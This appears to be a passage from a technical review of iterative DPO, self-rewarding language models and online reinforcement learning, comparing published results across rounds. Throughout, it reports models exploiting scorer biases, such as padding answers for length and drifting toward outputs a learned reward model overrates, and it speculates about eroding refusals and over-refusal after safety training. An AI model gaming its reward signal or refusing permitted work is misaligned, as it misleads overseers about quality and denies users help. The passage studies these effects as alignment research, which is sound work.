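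Sharpening improves a model only if its most likely responses are good, which has to be tested empirically. On reasoning tasks, they often are. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most likely one, which often beat greedy decoding. On MATH, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct solutions had visibly higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the selected responses preserved much of the gain over greedy decoding.

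However, log-probability is a poor substitute for the prompted judge in chat. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so this reward favours short responses, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model more than doubled the length of its answers. Voting is closer to the theory because it moves probability towards the final answer the model already gives most often.

### The 2026 guarantees

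Huang and colleagues analyse a single round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds, each using the current model's log-probability as the reward. They first prove that one round can fail. Let $\kappa_0$ be the coverage measure for the starting model and $n$ the number of samples per round. In the worst case, the new model gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts that is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, ignoring the size of the model class and logarithmic factors. A starting model that spreads its probability thinly therefore needs a great many samples.

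For $T$ rounds they prove an upper bound. With high probability, and up to the same factors,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model is not nearly certain of its most likely response $y_T^*$. On the right, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely responses, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its most likely response. The proof assumes that both are above zero and that the model class contains the optimal policy for each update. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated updates overcome a poor starting model, and that this explains why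 self-rewarding works.

The bound doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The definition of $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones. If the starting model gives its most likely response a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the shrinking term is never larger than the constant term beside it. Extra rounds can at most halve the bound, and a poor starting model still weakens it by lowering $c$. Defining $c$ over only the later models would make the exponential decay more meaningful, but it would also assume much of the confidence that the theorem is supposed to establish.

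The bound is almost uninformative for long responses. If the most likely response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its overall probability is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With 7,000 samples, $\sqrt{nc}$ is about 0.002. The shrinking term falls by a tenth of a percent per round, and the upper limit on the failure rate is far above 100%. The theory makes more sense for very short answers.

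Even there, the guarantee covers only the model's confidence, not its correctness. In the two-token example, exact updates with $\beta = 1$ raise the probability of the most likely response from 36% to 59%, then to 89% and 99.6%. Each update preserves the order of the responses, so the most likely response never changes. If that response is wrong, three rounds take the model from giving the wrong answer about a third of the time to giving it almost always, and this outcome still satisfies the guarantee.

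## What goes wrong over repeated rounds

Every loop described so far trains the model to produce more of what its scorer rates highly, including what the scorer overrates. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates answers that end with an offer of further help. Those answers win more pairs than they should, so training makes them more common. They then appear more often in the next round's samples, where the reward model overrates them again. Nothing in the loop corrects the error, because the only training signal comes from the same scorer.

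How fast an error grows depends on the scorer. A fixed reward model applies the same bias every round, whereas a self-judging model can favor a response more strongly as its own preference for it grows. Suppose the policy gives one of two equally good responses 1.65 times the probability of the other, and every round reaches its optimum and resets the reference. If a fixed reward model overrates the more probable response by half of $\beta$, each round multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, and after three rounds it is 7.4. If the reward is instead the policy's own log-probability, as in the theory of Fu and colleagues, and $\beta = 1$, each round squares the ratio, and after three rounds it is 55. Real training stops far short of these optima, but the difference in how the error grows still matters.

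In experiments, repeated rounds can lead to longer answers, falling scores, samples too similar to rank, and a judge that grows more confident but no more accurate. These problems often occur together, and few studies separate them cleanly.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-measured exploit because it is easy to count. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model more than doubled the length of its answers in two rounds. Shen and colleagues' models also gave longer answers over the rounds, although their ranker, PairRM, was external and fixed, so self-judging isn't necessary for this to happen. Stronger starting models were generally less affected, while two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct were badly affected.

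If the raw win rate rises while the length-controlled win rate stays flat, this suggests that the model is winning by writing longer responses. Comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses before training on them is a more direct check and needs no benchmark.

One can correct the bias in the labels or in the loss. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the two in one round of DICE on Zephyr 7B without any old pairs:

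| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| In the DPO loss, weaker | 16.3 | 19.2 | 2,629 |
| In the DPO loss, stronger | 16.0 | 16.1 | 2,030 |
| In the labels, set to equalise lengths | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| In the labels, twice as strong | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |

Correcting the labels worked best, though the comparison included only two strengths of the loss penalty. As the last row shows, doubling the penalty made short answers the new exploit, and most of the gain disappeared.

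Changing the loss can also make answers longer. SimPO averages log-probability over tokens, partly to control length, but in Shen and colleagues' iterative runs it produced much longer answers than the other losses. Their own loss, AIPO, relies on the reference model's preferences. That model usually gives longer responses lower probabilities, so AIPO tends to favour pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. This is only partly a length penalty, because the correlation between the reference model's preference and the difference in length is −0.47.

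### Gains that reverse

The clearest reversal comes from an appendix in which Chen, Liu and colleagues ran a third round of DICE and of the prompted judge, their strongest baseline. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
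| Zephyr 7B, prompted judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |

On Llama 3, the prompted judge left the model worse than it started, and DICE lost about three quarters of its gain. Raw win rates also fell, so the length adjustment didn't cause the drop. Length bias in the labels is also an unlikely cause for the prompted judge, because the search for a length penalty that would balance its pairs returned zero. Chen, Liu and colleagues reused the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would have helped.

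Wang, He and colleagues (2024) followed a loop for longer in *CREAM*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 3,400 human-written examples, then sampled five responses per prompt and used the implicit reward to choose the best and worst. The prompts came from the original examples and the training sets of four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on five tests, including GSM8K. CREAM is their modified loss, explained below.

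| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

Plain self-rewarding gained less than one point, then lost more than twelve. GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.4% after SFT to 59.3% by the end. The weaker Llama 2's average fell from 49.4% to 48.0% in the first round and to 40.1% in the second.

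Reversal isn't inevitable, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds. The length-controlled win rate started at 8.7% and rose to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. They used new prompts in each round and had first trained the judge on 1,871 examples of judging, checked with GPT-4o. The DICE baseline had neither new prompts nor this judge training. Either could explain the difference in results, but the starting models also differed, and neither study tested these factors separately.

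Other loops did worse in the same experiment. SPIN fluctuated between 5.0% and 8.9% over four rounds and never clearly improved on the starting model. Supervised training on the model's top-rated answers peaked at 9.6% in the second round and fell to 6.6% by the fourth.

A common remedy is to keep some of the original preference pairs in every round. With DICE, the best share of old pairs was half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3. Mixing in old pairs at these shares raised the win rate from 18.9% to 20.7% on Zephyr, but only from 26.9% to 27.6% on Llama 3. The three-round runs used the same mixtures and their gains still reversed, so old pairs can at most delay the problem. Training on old pairs alone isn't safe either, since Zephyr collapsed when trained that way in the earlier comparison.

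### Samples too alike to rank

Preference training makes winning responses more likely, so samples in later rounds vary less. If the true scores of the best and worst samples differ by only 0.1, then under the Bradley–Terry model a person has a 52.5% chance of preferring the labelled winner. The label is almost random, but DPO treats it the same as a label on an obvious mistake.

This loss of variety occurs even with a perfect scorer. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions with known answers. In each round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem and used the correct ones for SFT, or paired correct with incorrect ones for DPO. They also tried alternating SFT and DPO. Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. Under iterative DPO, Mistral went from 61.8%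 to 71.0% on GSM8K.

Mistral's solutions became more alike over repeated rounds. They contained fewer distinct word sequences, their sentence embeddings became more similar, and a smaller share of their equations were distinct. Variety fell among both correct and incorrect solutions. Iterative DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than iterative SFT did.

Wu, Li and Liu then tested whether the trained model could solve problems that had been out of its reach. They took the problems that only the later model answered correctly with greedy decoding and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them, which supports the idea of sharpening. The evidence is weak for multiple-choice questions, though, because 64 guesses among five options will almost always include the right one.

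In their other test, they trained on GSM8K and measured accuracy on algebra problems from MATH, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating method reduced overall accuracy. Iterative DPO raised it, but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They conclude that DPO improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but the gap alone doesn't show this. They define the gap as the difference in accuracy divided by accuracy on the easiest level, so it can widen even if both levels improve. For example, if the easiest level rose from 40% to 60% and the hardest from 10% to 12%, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.80.

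Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the winning and losing responses from each round of self-rewarding training, so changes in the model's own judge couldn't affect the comparison. Over the run, the average score gap between winners and losers shrank ninefold, and their internal representations became more similar.

They argue that this makes the training signal vanish. For one pair, let $m = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$ be the margin, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

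$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

If the winning and losing responses are nearly identical, the two gradients in the last bracket almost cancel. Assuming that these gradients vary smoothly with a response's internal representation, their difference is provably at most a constant times the distance between the two representations.

The narrowing gap could explain why training stalls, but a vanishing signal should leave the model unchanged rather than make it worse. Shen and colleagues worry about almost the opposite problem, that forcing a model to separate two similar, highly probable responses produces updates that are too large. Unreliable labels are a simpler explanation for actual decline. The plain self-rewarding model also improved on AlpacaEval in every round despite the narrowing gap, although later gains were mostly smaller.

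The proposed remedy takes many of the losing responses from an older model. In each round, the current model and the original SFT model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The winner is the current model's best response, and the loser is the worst response from either model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses to each prompt. If the best of these scores higher than the existing winner, it replaces that winner, and the current model is trained again on the improved pairs.

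Each round of Wang, Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. Their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, against 19.9% for self-rewarding, and scored 14.6% on Arena-Hard, where self-rewarding's best score was 9.4%. Four rounds with older rejected responses but no future model reached 25.7% and 13.4%, so the older rejected responses account for most of the gain.

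The method also worked on larger models, but its advantage shrank to about three points on Llama 3.1 70B. On a 3B model, it raised the raw win rate from 3.4% to 8.2% but left the length-controlled rate at 3.4%, which suggests that the gain came mostly from longer answers. In principle, using old responses as the losers more often also makes the pairs less informative about the current policy's mistakes.

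### A judge that grows surer, not better

If two equally good responses have implicit rewards that differ by 0.05, the policy's Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring one is better is 51%. Self-labelling records that response as the definite winner, and DPO might then widen the margin to 1.0, which raises the probability to 73%. In the next round, the judge assigns such responses a much higher probability of being better, although training has added no new information about their quality.

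The training loss can fall even when the labels are wrong. Wang, He and colleagues' proof that their self-labelling procedure converges relies on each step lowering the loss. Relabelling does this by switching any label that contradicts the model's own ranking, and training does it by fitting the model to the new labels. The proof doesn't require the labels to be correct, and neither does Fu and colleagues' guarantee.

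CREAM checks whether successive models agree as judges by having the current and previous models rank the same five responses. It measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of response pairs that both models order the same way minus the share they order differently. Under plain self-rewarding, $\tau$ averaged −0.22 for the first comparison and −0.08 for the next, so the models disagreed more often than they agreed. In the first comparison, they chose the same best and worst responses for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

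CREAM turns agreement into a rate $C = (\tau+1)/2$, averages it over all prompts, and trains on each pair in both orders:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

If the judges order eight of the ten pairs the same way, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. This loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, which corresponds to a preference probability of 80%, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With $C = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero.

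With this loss, agreement rose to 0.46 and then 0.84, and accuracy held up over five rounds. Much of the benefit may come simply from making the labels less certain. On Llama 2, CREAM averaged 50.5% after two rounds, compared with 49.9% when a hand-picked constant replaced the calculated $C$ and 40.1% for the plain method. On Llama 3, the calculated $C$ made more difference, with 83.4% against 81.3% for the constant.

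A judge can agree with its predecessor and still be wrong. If it makes the same mistake every time, $C = 1$ and CREAM becomes ordinary DPO just when the mistake has become entrenched. $C$ is also a single average for the whole round, so it doesn't separate clear pairs from doubtful ones. Wang, He and colleagues found that CREAM ranked responses more accurately than the baselines, but no method exceeded about 70% accuracy. Comparing the current judge with an outside reward model instead of the previous judge improved Llama 2's results on four of the five tests, while results on Llama 3 were mixed.

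Some prompted judges drift more than others. The meta-judge soon became biased towards high scores, while the step-by-step judge in mathematics, which had an easier task and better seed data, remained about as accurate as it was at the start.

### Honesty and refusals

These studies mostly measured helpfulness and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about safety. Their closest measure of honesty across rounds is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, plain self-rewarding raised accuracy from 50.5% to 51.6% in the first round, after which it stayed between 51.8% and 51.9%. Their own method reached 54.4%. Repeated rounds did no visible harm on this test, but a model can avoid popular myths and still flatter users or invent sources.

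Self-rewarding training could make refusals rarer with each round if the training prompts include dangerous requests. The five-point judging prompt gives points for addressing the question and none for declining a dangerous request, so a compliant answer would probably score higher than a refusal. This is an inference from the wording of the judging prompt, not a measured result.

### Self-judging and fixed reward models

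Even when the reward model is fixed, the policy can move away from the text that model was trained on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in an experiment in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They treated the scores of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and used its preferences to train a second reward model, much as a real project would use human preferences. They then trained Llama 3 models online against one reward model or the other, and always measured success with the NVIDIA model.

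With the true judge as scorer, the 70B model beat its SFT version on 85.7% of test prompts. With the learned reward model, it won on only 52.9%. During training, the learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell. The policy had come to produce responses that the learned model overrated, and this could not be detected from that model's scores alone. A better reward model might have stayed accurate for longer, since Sun and colleagues did not try to find the best way to train one.

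The same study shows that repetition alone doesn't cause the problem. When the true judge scored every round, the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts kept rising for three rounds, from 85.5% to 93.8%. The true judge is correct by definition in this setup, so there was no scoring error to amplify.

*CREAM* directly compares self-judging with a fixed outside scorer, a trained reward model improved with the benchmarks' own answers. With the outside scorer, Llama 2 averaged 58.9% in the first round and 59.4% in the second, while the self-judged version fell to 40.1%. Llama 3 also did better with the outside scorer than with plain self-rewarding, but its average slipped from 83.1% to 82.1%, and its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 76.0%. These scores fell even though the benchmark answers gave the outside scorer an advantage.

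An outside judge also has to be good enough to improve on self-judging. When Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with an external 6B judge, results were about the same, while a 13B judge from the same family clearly improved them. For teams that can afford human labels, Sun and colleagues recommend collecting new preference data in every round, as Meta did for Llama 3. This deals with both kinds of drift, because people judge the policy's current responses.

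## How close iterative DPO comes to online reinforcement learning

Iterative DPO trains on responses that go out of date during each round, while online reinforcement learning samples new ones at every update. Measuring how much this delay hurts performance requires runs that use the same starting model, prompts and rewards and differ only in how often the generator receives new weights. Lanchantin and colleagues came closest to such a comparison in 2025. They found that updating the generator periodically recovered nearly all of the gain from online training, although even their slowest schedule updated it more often than most iterative DPO recipes do. In earlier experiments, iterative DPO performed far worse than PPO on programming problems, but differences in data and tuning probably explain much of that gap.

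### Refreshing the generator less often

Lanchantin and colleagues started all their main runs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they used about 260,000 NuminaMath problems and a program that checked each final answer. For DPO, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped problems where the responses were all right or all wrong. For chat, they used 1,000 real user prompts and scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for DPO. GRPO used the same rewards directly.

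These are the accuracies in mathematics, with the share of online DPO's gain on Math500 that each method achieved:

| Training | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath test (%) | AMC23 (%) | Share of online DPO's Math500 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 56% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 102% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 87% |
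| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 100% |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 95% |

Offline DPO recovered roughly half of the online gain on each test. The rows below it in the table differ by at most 1.7 points on Math500, where each score has a standard error of about 1.2, so the dip at $s = 10$ is probably noise. The NuminaMath test is larger and has a standard error of about half a point. On that test, both semi-online runs recovered about 95% of the gain, and offline DPO recovered 44%.

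The chat results, with GPT-4o as the judge, show a bigger penalty for offline training:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Share of online DPO's gain | Arena-Hard (%) | Share of online DPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | | 27.8 | |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 24% | 38.2 | 46% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 61.1 | 94% | 43.0 | 67% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 58.5 | 86% | 49.8 | 97% |
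| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 62.8 | 100% | 50.4 | 100% |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 88% | 54.3 | 117% |

The only weak semi-online score is on Arena-Hard at $s = 10$, and it depends on the judge. With an older GPT-4 as the judge, that model scored 59.4%, almost the same as online DPO's 60.1%. GRPO beats online DPO on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o is the judge but trails it by five points when the older GPT-4 is. Lanchantin and colleagues describe online DPO as slightly better than GRPO overall, but it is safer to conclude that neither has a consistent lead.

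This supports ordinary iterative DPO only in part, because these runs refreshed more often. The mathematics runs used 64 problems per update, so $s = 100$ means 6,400 problems between refreshes and about 40 refreshes in one pass through the data. The *RLHF Workflow* recipe used 20,000 prompts per round and stopped after three rounds. In the chat runs, $s = 10$ covers only 320 prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried $s = 100$ for chat, or about three passes over the same 1,000 prompts between refreshes, and found it too unstable with their settings. The experiment therefore shows that a group can skip most refreshes, but not whether three long rounds would do as well.

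In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also updated the reference model along with the generator, while offline DPO kept it fixed. Resetting the reference weakens the effective KL penalty, as the formula for repeated rounds shows, so this could explain some of the gap between offline and semi-online DPO in mathematics. The chat runs kept the reference fixed throughout and still produced a large gap, so they are clearer evidence that fresh responses help.

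Two further limits apply to both tasks. The standard errors in mathematics come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, so they don't measure how much a result would change if training were repeated. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested only one starting model because they had limited computing power.

DPO trains on only two of the responses to each prompt and discards the rest. To test whether this matters, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct response with every incorrect one and averaged the DPO losses. Performance hardly changed, and adding the GRPO loss made no substantial difference either. On these problems, the recency of the responses mattered far more than the choice of loss.

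The kind of reward also mattered. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, and training on mathematics alone raised AlpacaEval 2 by only about four points. Training on both from the start gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, roughly matching or beating each specialised model. Training on them in sequence was riskier, as a model trained on mathematics and then on chat reached 78.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell to 33.3% on Math500.

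### Divergence and collapse

The good scores required some tuning. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that raising $\epsilon$ in the Adam optimiser made this less common. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size plus $\epsilon$. If a gradient stays at one millionth, the step is 99% of the learning rate when $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, but only 1% when $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$. DPO's gradients become small once the model separates a pair well, and nearly full-sized steps in noisy directions can then do damage. The larger $\epsilon$ slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset.

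Response length could collapse as well. Early in the mathematics runs, the model's shorter responses were more often correct than its longer ones, so the preferred responses tended to be short. When the reference model stayed fixed during online DPO, training sometimes exaggerated this tendency until the model wrote extremely short answers and its accuracy dropped. Updating the reference model avoided the collapse, and responses then gradually grew longer. In chat, the reward model favoured long answers, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward.

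A third problem, falling entropy, affected GRPO as much as DPO. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and in mathematics training it fell sharply in every regime except offline DPO. It may have fallen there too, since it was measured on stored responses instead of the current model's own. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same response each time, so for more problems the responses are all right or all wrong and can't form a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for entropy at four different strengths, but couldn't keep entropy stable. Chat training reduced entropy less, perhaps because its rewards are graded instead of simply right or wrong.

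*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* called the added likelihood term on winning responses crucial for iterative DPO on reasoning, but it made no difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs. They attribute this to the winning responses' probabilities not falling much. The term may therefore matter mainly when rounds are long and the responses have time to go stale.

### A large gap on programming problems

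The main evidence against iterative DPO comes from an older paper, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. Its scores are now only of historical interest, but the differences between the methods still need explaining.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, iterative DPO came fairly close to PPO. The SFT version of Llama 2 7B had an average score of 0.532 from a separate reward model not used in training. Offline DPO raised this to 0.611, iterative DPO to 0.678 and PPO to 0.718, so iterative DPO achieved 78% of PPO's gain and offline DPO 42%. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, judged by GPT-4, PPO won 36, iterative DPO won 28 and 36 were ties, which is too small a difference to establish a winner.

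In safety training, iterative DPO produced safe responses 99.9% of the time after four rounds, compared with 99.5% for PPO and 52.1% for the SFT model. But an evaluation model rated its helpfulness at −2.96, below the SFT model's −2.12 and PPO's +1.69. The safety rate had already reached 99.7% after the second round, and the next two rounds barely improved helpfulness. The DPO model may have learned to refuse too often, since a refusal nearly always counts as safe, though Xu, Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

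Iterative DPO failed at programming. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained versions of Code Llama on competition problems, using test cases to decide whether a program was correct. On CodeContests, the harder of two datasets, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the public tests, and submitted up to ten for the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of problems. PPO raised that to 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a specialised system DeepMind released in 2022. Iterative DPO lowered the SFT model's score to 3.2%. Offline DPO lowered it to zero, and many of the programs it produced were meaningless.

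The other dataset, APPS, has three levels of difficulty. This table shows the share of problems solved in five attempts at the easiest and hardest levels:

| Code Llama size and level | SFT (%) | Iterative DPO (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B, competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13B, introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13B, competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
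| 34B, introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B, competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO performed worse than its starting model every time. PPO also failed to improve the 7B model, but its gains grew with model size. Reward-model errors can't explain these results, because the labels came from test cases and were nearly perfect.

### Token-level credit as an explanation

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) offered a theoretical explanation. A program can fail because of one wrong character, and PPO's value network helps identify which part caused the failure. DPO and GRPO treat a response as a single unit.

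Let $V$ be the expected final reward given what the model has written so far. With exact values, the policy gradient adds up one term per token $w_t$:

$$\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}), \qquad A_t = V(x, w_{\le t}) - V(x, w_{<t})$$

The advantage $A_t$ is the change in expected reward that the token causes. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of passing before the model writes anything. A sound opening raises this to 60%, a wrong loop condition lowers it to 5%, and the finished program fails. The opening has an advantage of +0.30, the loop condition −0.55, and the remainder −0.05. With an accurate value network, PPO would reinforce the opening and discourage the loop condition.

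GRPO compares the program's reward of 0 with the group's average of 0.3 and gives every token −0.3, including the sound opening. This error averages out over many samples. Of the programs that share the opening, 60% pass and receive +0.7, while 40% fail and receive −0.3, for an average of $0.6 \times 0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = +0.30$, which is the advantage PPO would assign. He, Xia and colleagues prove more generally that rewards for whole responses are enough to estimate the token-level gradient correctly on average, though GRPO's estimates are noisier. He, Xia and colleagues also argue that DPO's underlying objective is equivalent to GRPO's apart from the KL penalty, and they expect a well-trained PPO to outperform both.

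The paper reports no experiments, and the explanation doesn't fit the evidence very well. Noisier estimates should make learning slower, but they don't obviously explain a drop from 15.2% to 3.2%. He, Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that PPO needs a well-initialised value network when the only reward is pass or fail, and may otherwise underperform. The programming experiments, where PPO did best, used only that kind of reward. Token-level credit may still account for some of PPO's advantage on the larger models, but something else must have gone wrong with DPO.

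### Tuning, stale winners and the number of rounds

Tuning is a strong candidate, because PPO failed in these experiments too until Xu, Fu and colleagues improved it. With a basic setup and a batch size of 64, PPO cut the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, which would have made iterative DPO look better at 34.2%. Normalising the advantages brought PPO's score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to the final 44.4%.

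DPO received less of this attention. Xu, Fu and colleagues tried several batch sizes and values of $\beta$, and on APPS the choice of $\beta$ made little difference. But they trained DPO on code for one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and PPO for 16 epochs at $10^{-5}$. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They stopped DPO early because its performance was deteriorating, so more training with the same settings wouldn't have helped. Lanchantin and colleagues saw similar sudden failures and reduced them by changing the optimiser.

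The training pairs also differed. Xu, Fu and colleagues sampled five programs per APPS problem, and if none was correct they used a solution from the dataset as the winner. This probably happened often, since even the 34B SFT model solved only about a tenth of interview-level test problems in five attempts. Many pairs therefore compared a program the model had just written with one it might never write. Lanchantin and colleagues dropped problems for which the model gave no correct response, so both responses in every pair came from the model. Other APPS results also show DPO's sensitivity to unfamiliar text. Without SFT, the pretrained 13B model solved an average of 0.24% of problems after DPO and 13.8% after PPO. When it was first fine-tuned on the dataset's solutions, it solved 12.8% after DPO and 15.1% after PPO.

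The refresh schedule could matter too. PPO split each batch of 512 samples into four updates before sampling again, roughly $s = 4$ on Lanchantin and colleagues' scale. Iterative DPO on the safety data ran for four rounds in total. The paper doesn't report the number of rounds for code, and no experiment has varied it on these problems.

These differences make the programming result weak evidence about the DPO loss. A method that has reached its limit should level off near its best score, but these models ended below where they began, which looks more like training that broke down. Still, the failures are a reason for caution on hard tasks, where correct samples are rare and plain DPO is easy to get wrong. The two sets of experiments also differ in task and base model. Rerunning CodeContests with frequent refreshes and only self-generated pairs would help show whether the loss caused the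 failures.

### DPO, PPO and GRPO by task

Other comparisons with RL mostly use offline DPO, so they give some idea of how much ground the iterative version has to make up. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with both methods on each of five preference datasets. PPO's reward models learned from the same pairs as DPO. Averaged over the datasets, PPO's lead was:

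| Category | PPO minus DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

Only PPO's coding advantage appears with all five datasets. Its safety advantage comes almost entirely from one of them, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena users, with which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. Without that dataset, DPO is slightly ahead on safety. Most of the reasoning advantage also comes from a single dataset. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning when given a math problem, which could explain some of the difference. PPO's average lead of 0.7 is also small compared with the effect of the data. Across 14 datasets, DPO models' overall scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

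Comparisons from 2025 found a larger gap on chat. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama and Qwen models to write out a plan before answering, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scoring only the answer. They ran DPO, PPO and GRPO on about 7,500 prompts. They call their DPO "on-policy", but all eight responses per prompt came from the model as it was before DPO began, so this is the same arrangement as Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run. The scores are averages over three chat benchmarks:

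| Starting model | After SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO | DPO's share of GRPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 | 32% |

For matching models that answered without a plan, DPO's share was between 29% and 49%. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO recovered between 24% and 56% of the online gain on the tests above. The agreement is only rough, since the two papers use different benchmarks and settings, but it suggests that much of DPO's disadvantage here comes from never refreshing the responses. If so, an iterative version, which Bhaskar and colleagues didn't run, would close a good part of the gap.

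A single round of DPO did especially badly when training started from a pretrained model with no SFT. Llama-3.1-8B began at −28.7 on the chat average (one of the benchmarks allows negative scores), and DPO raised it only to −21.1, whereas GRPO reached 15.6. When a model can barely answer a prompt, even the best of its eight attempts is poor, and it never trains on better ones unless the data is refreshed. PPO was also unreliable in this setting. It worked on Llama but barely improved Qwen2.5-7B, from −20.8 to −19.4.

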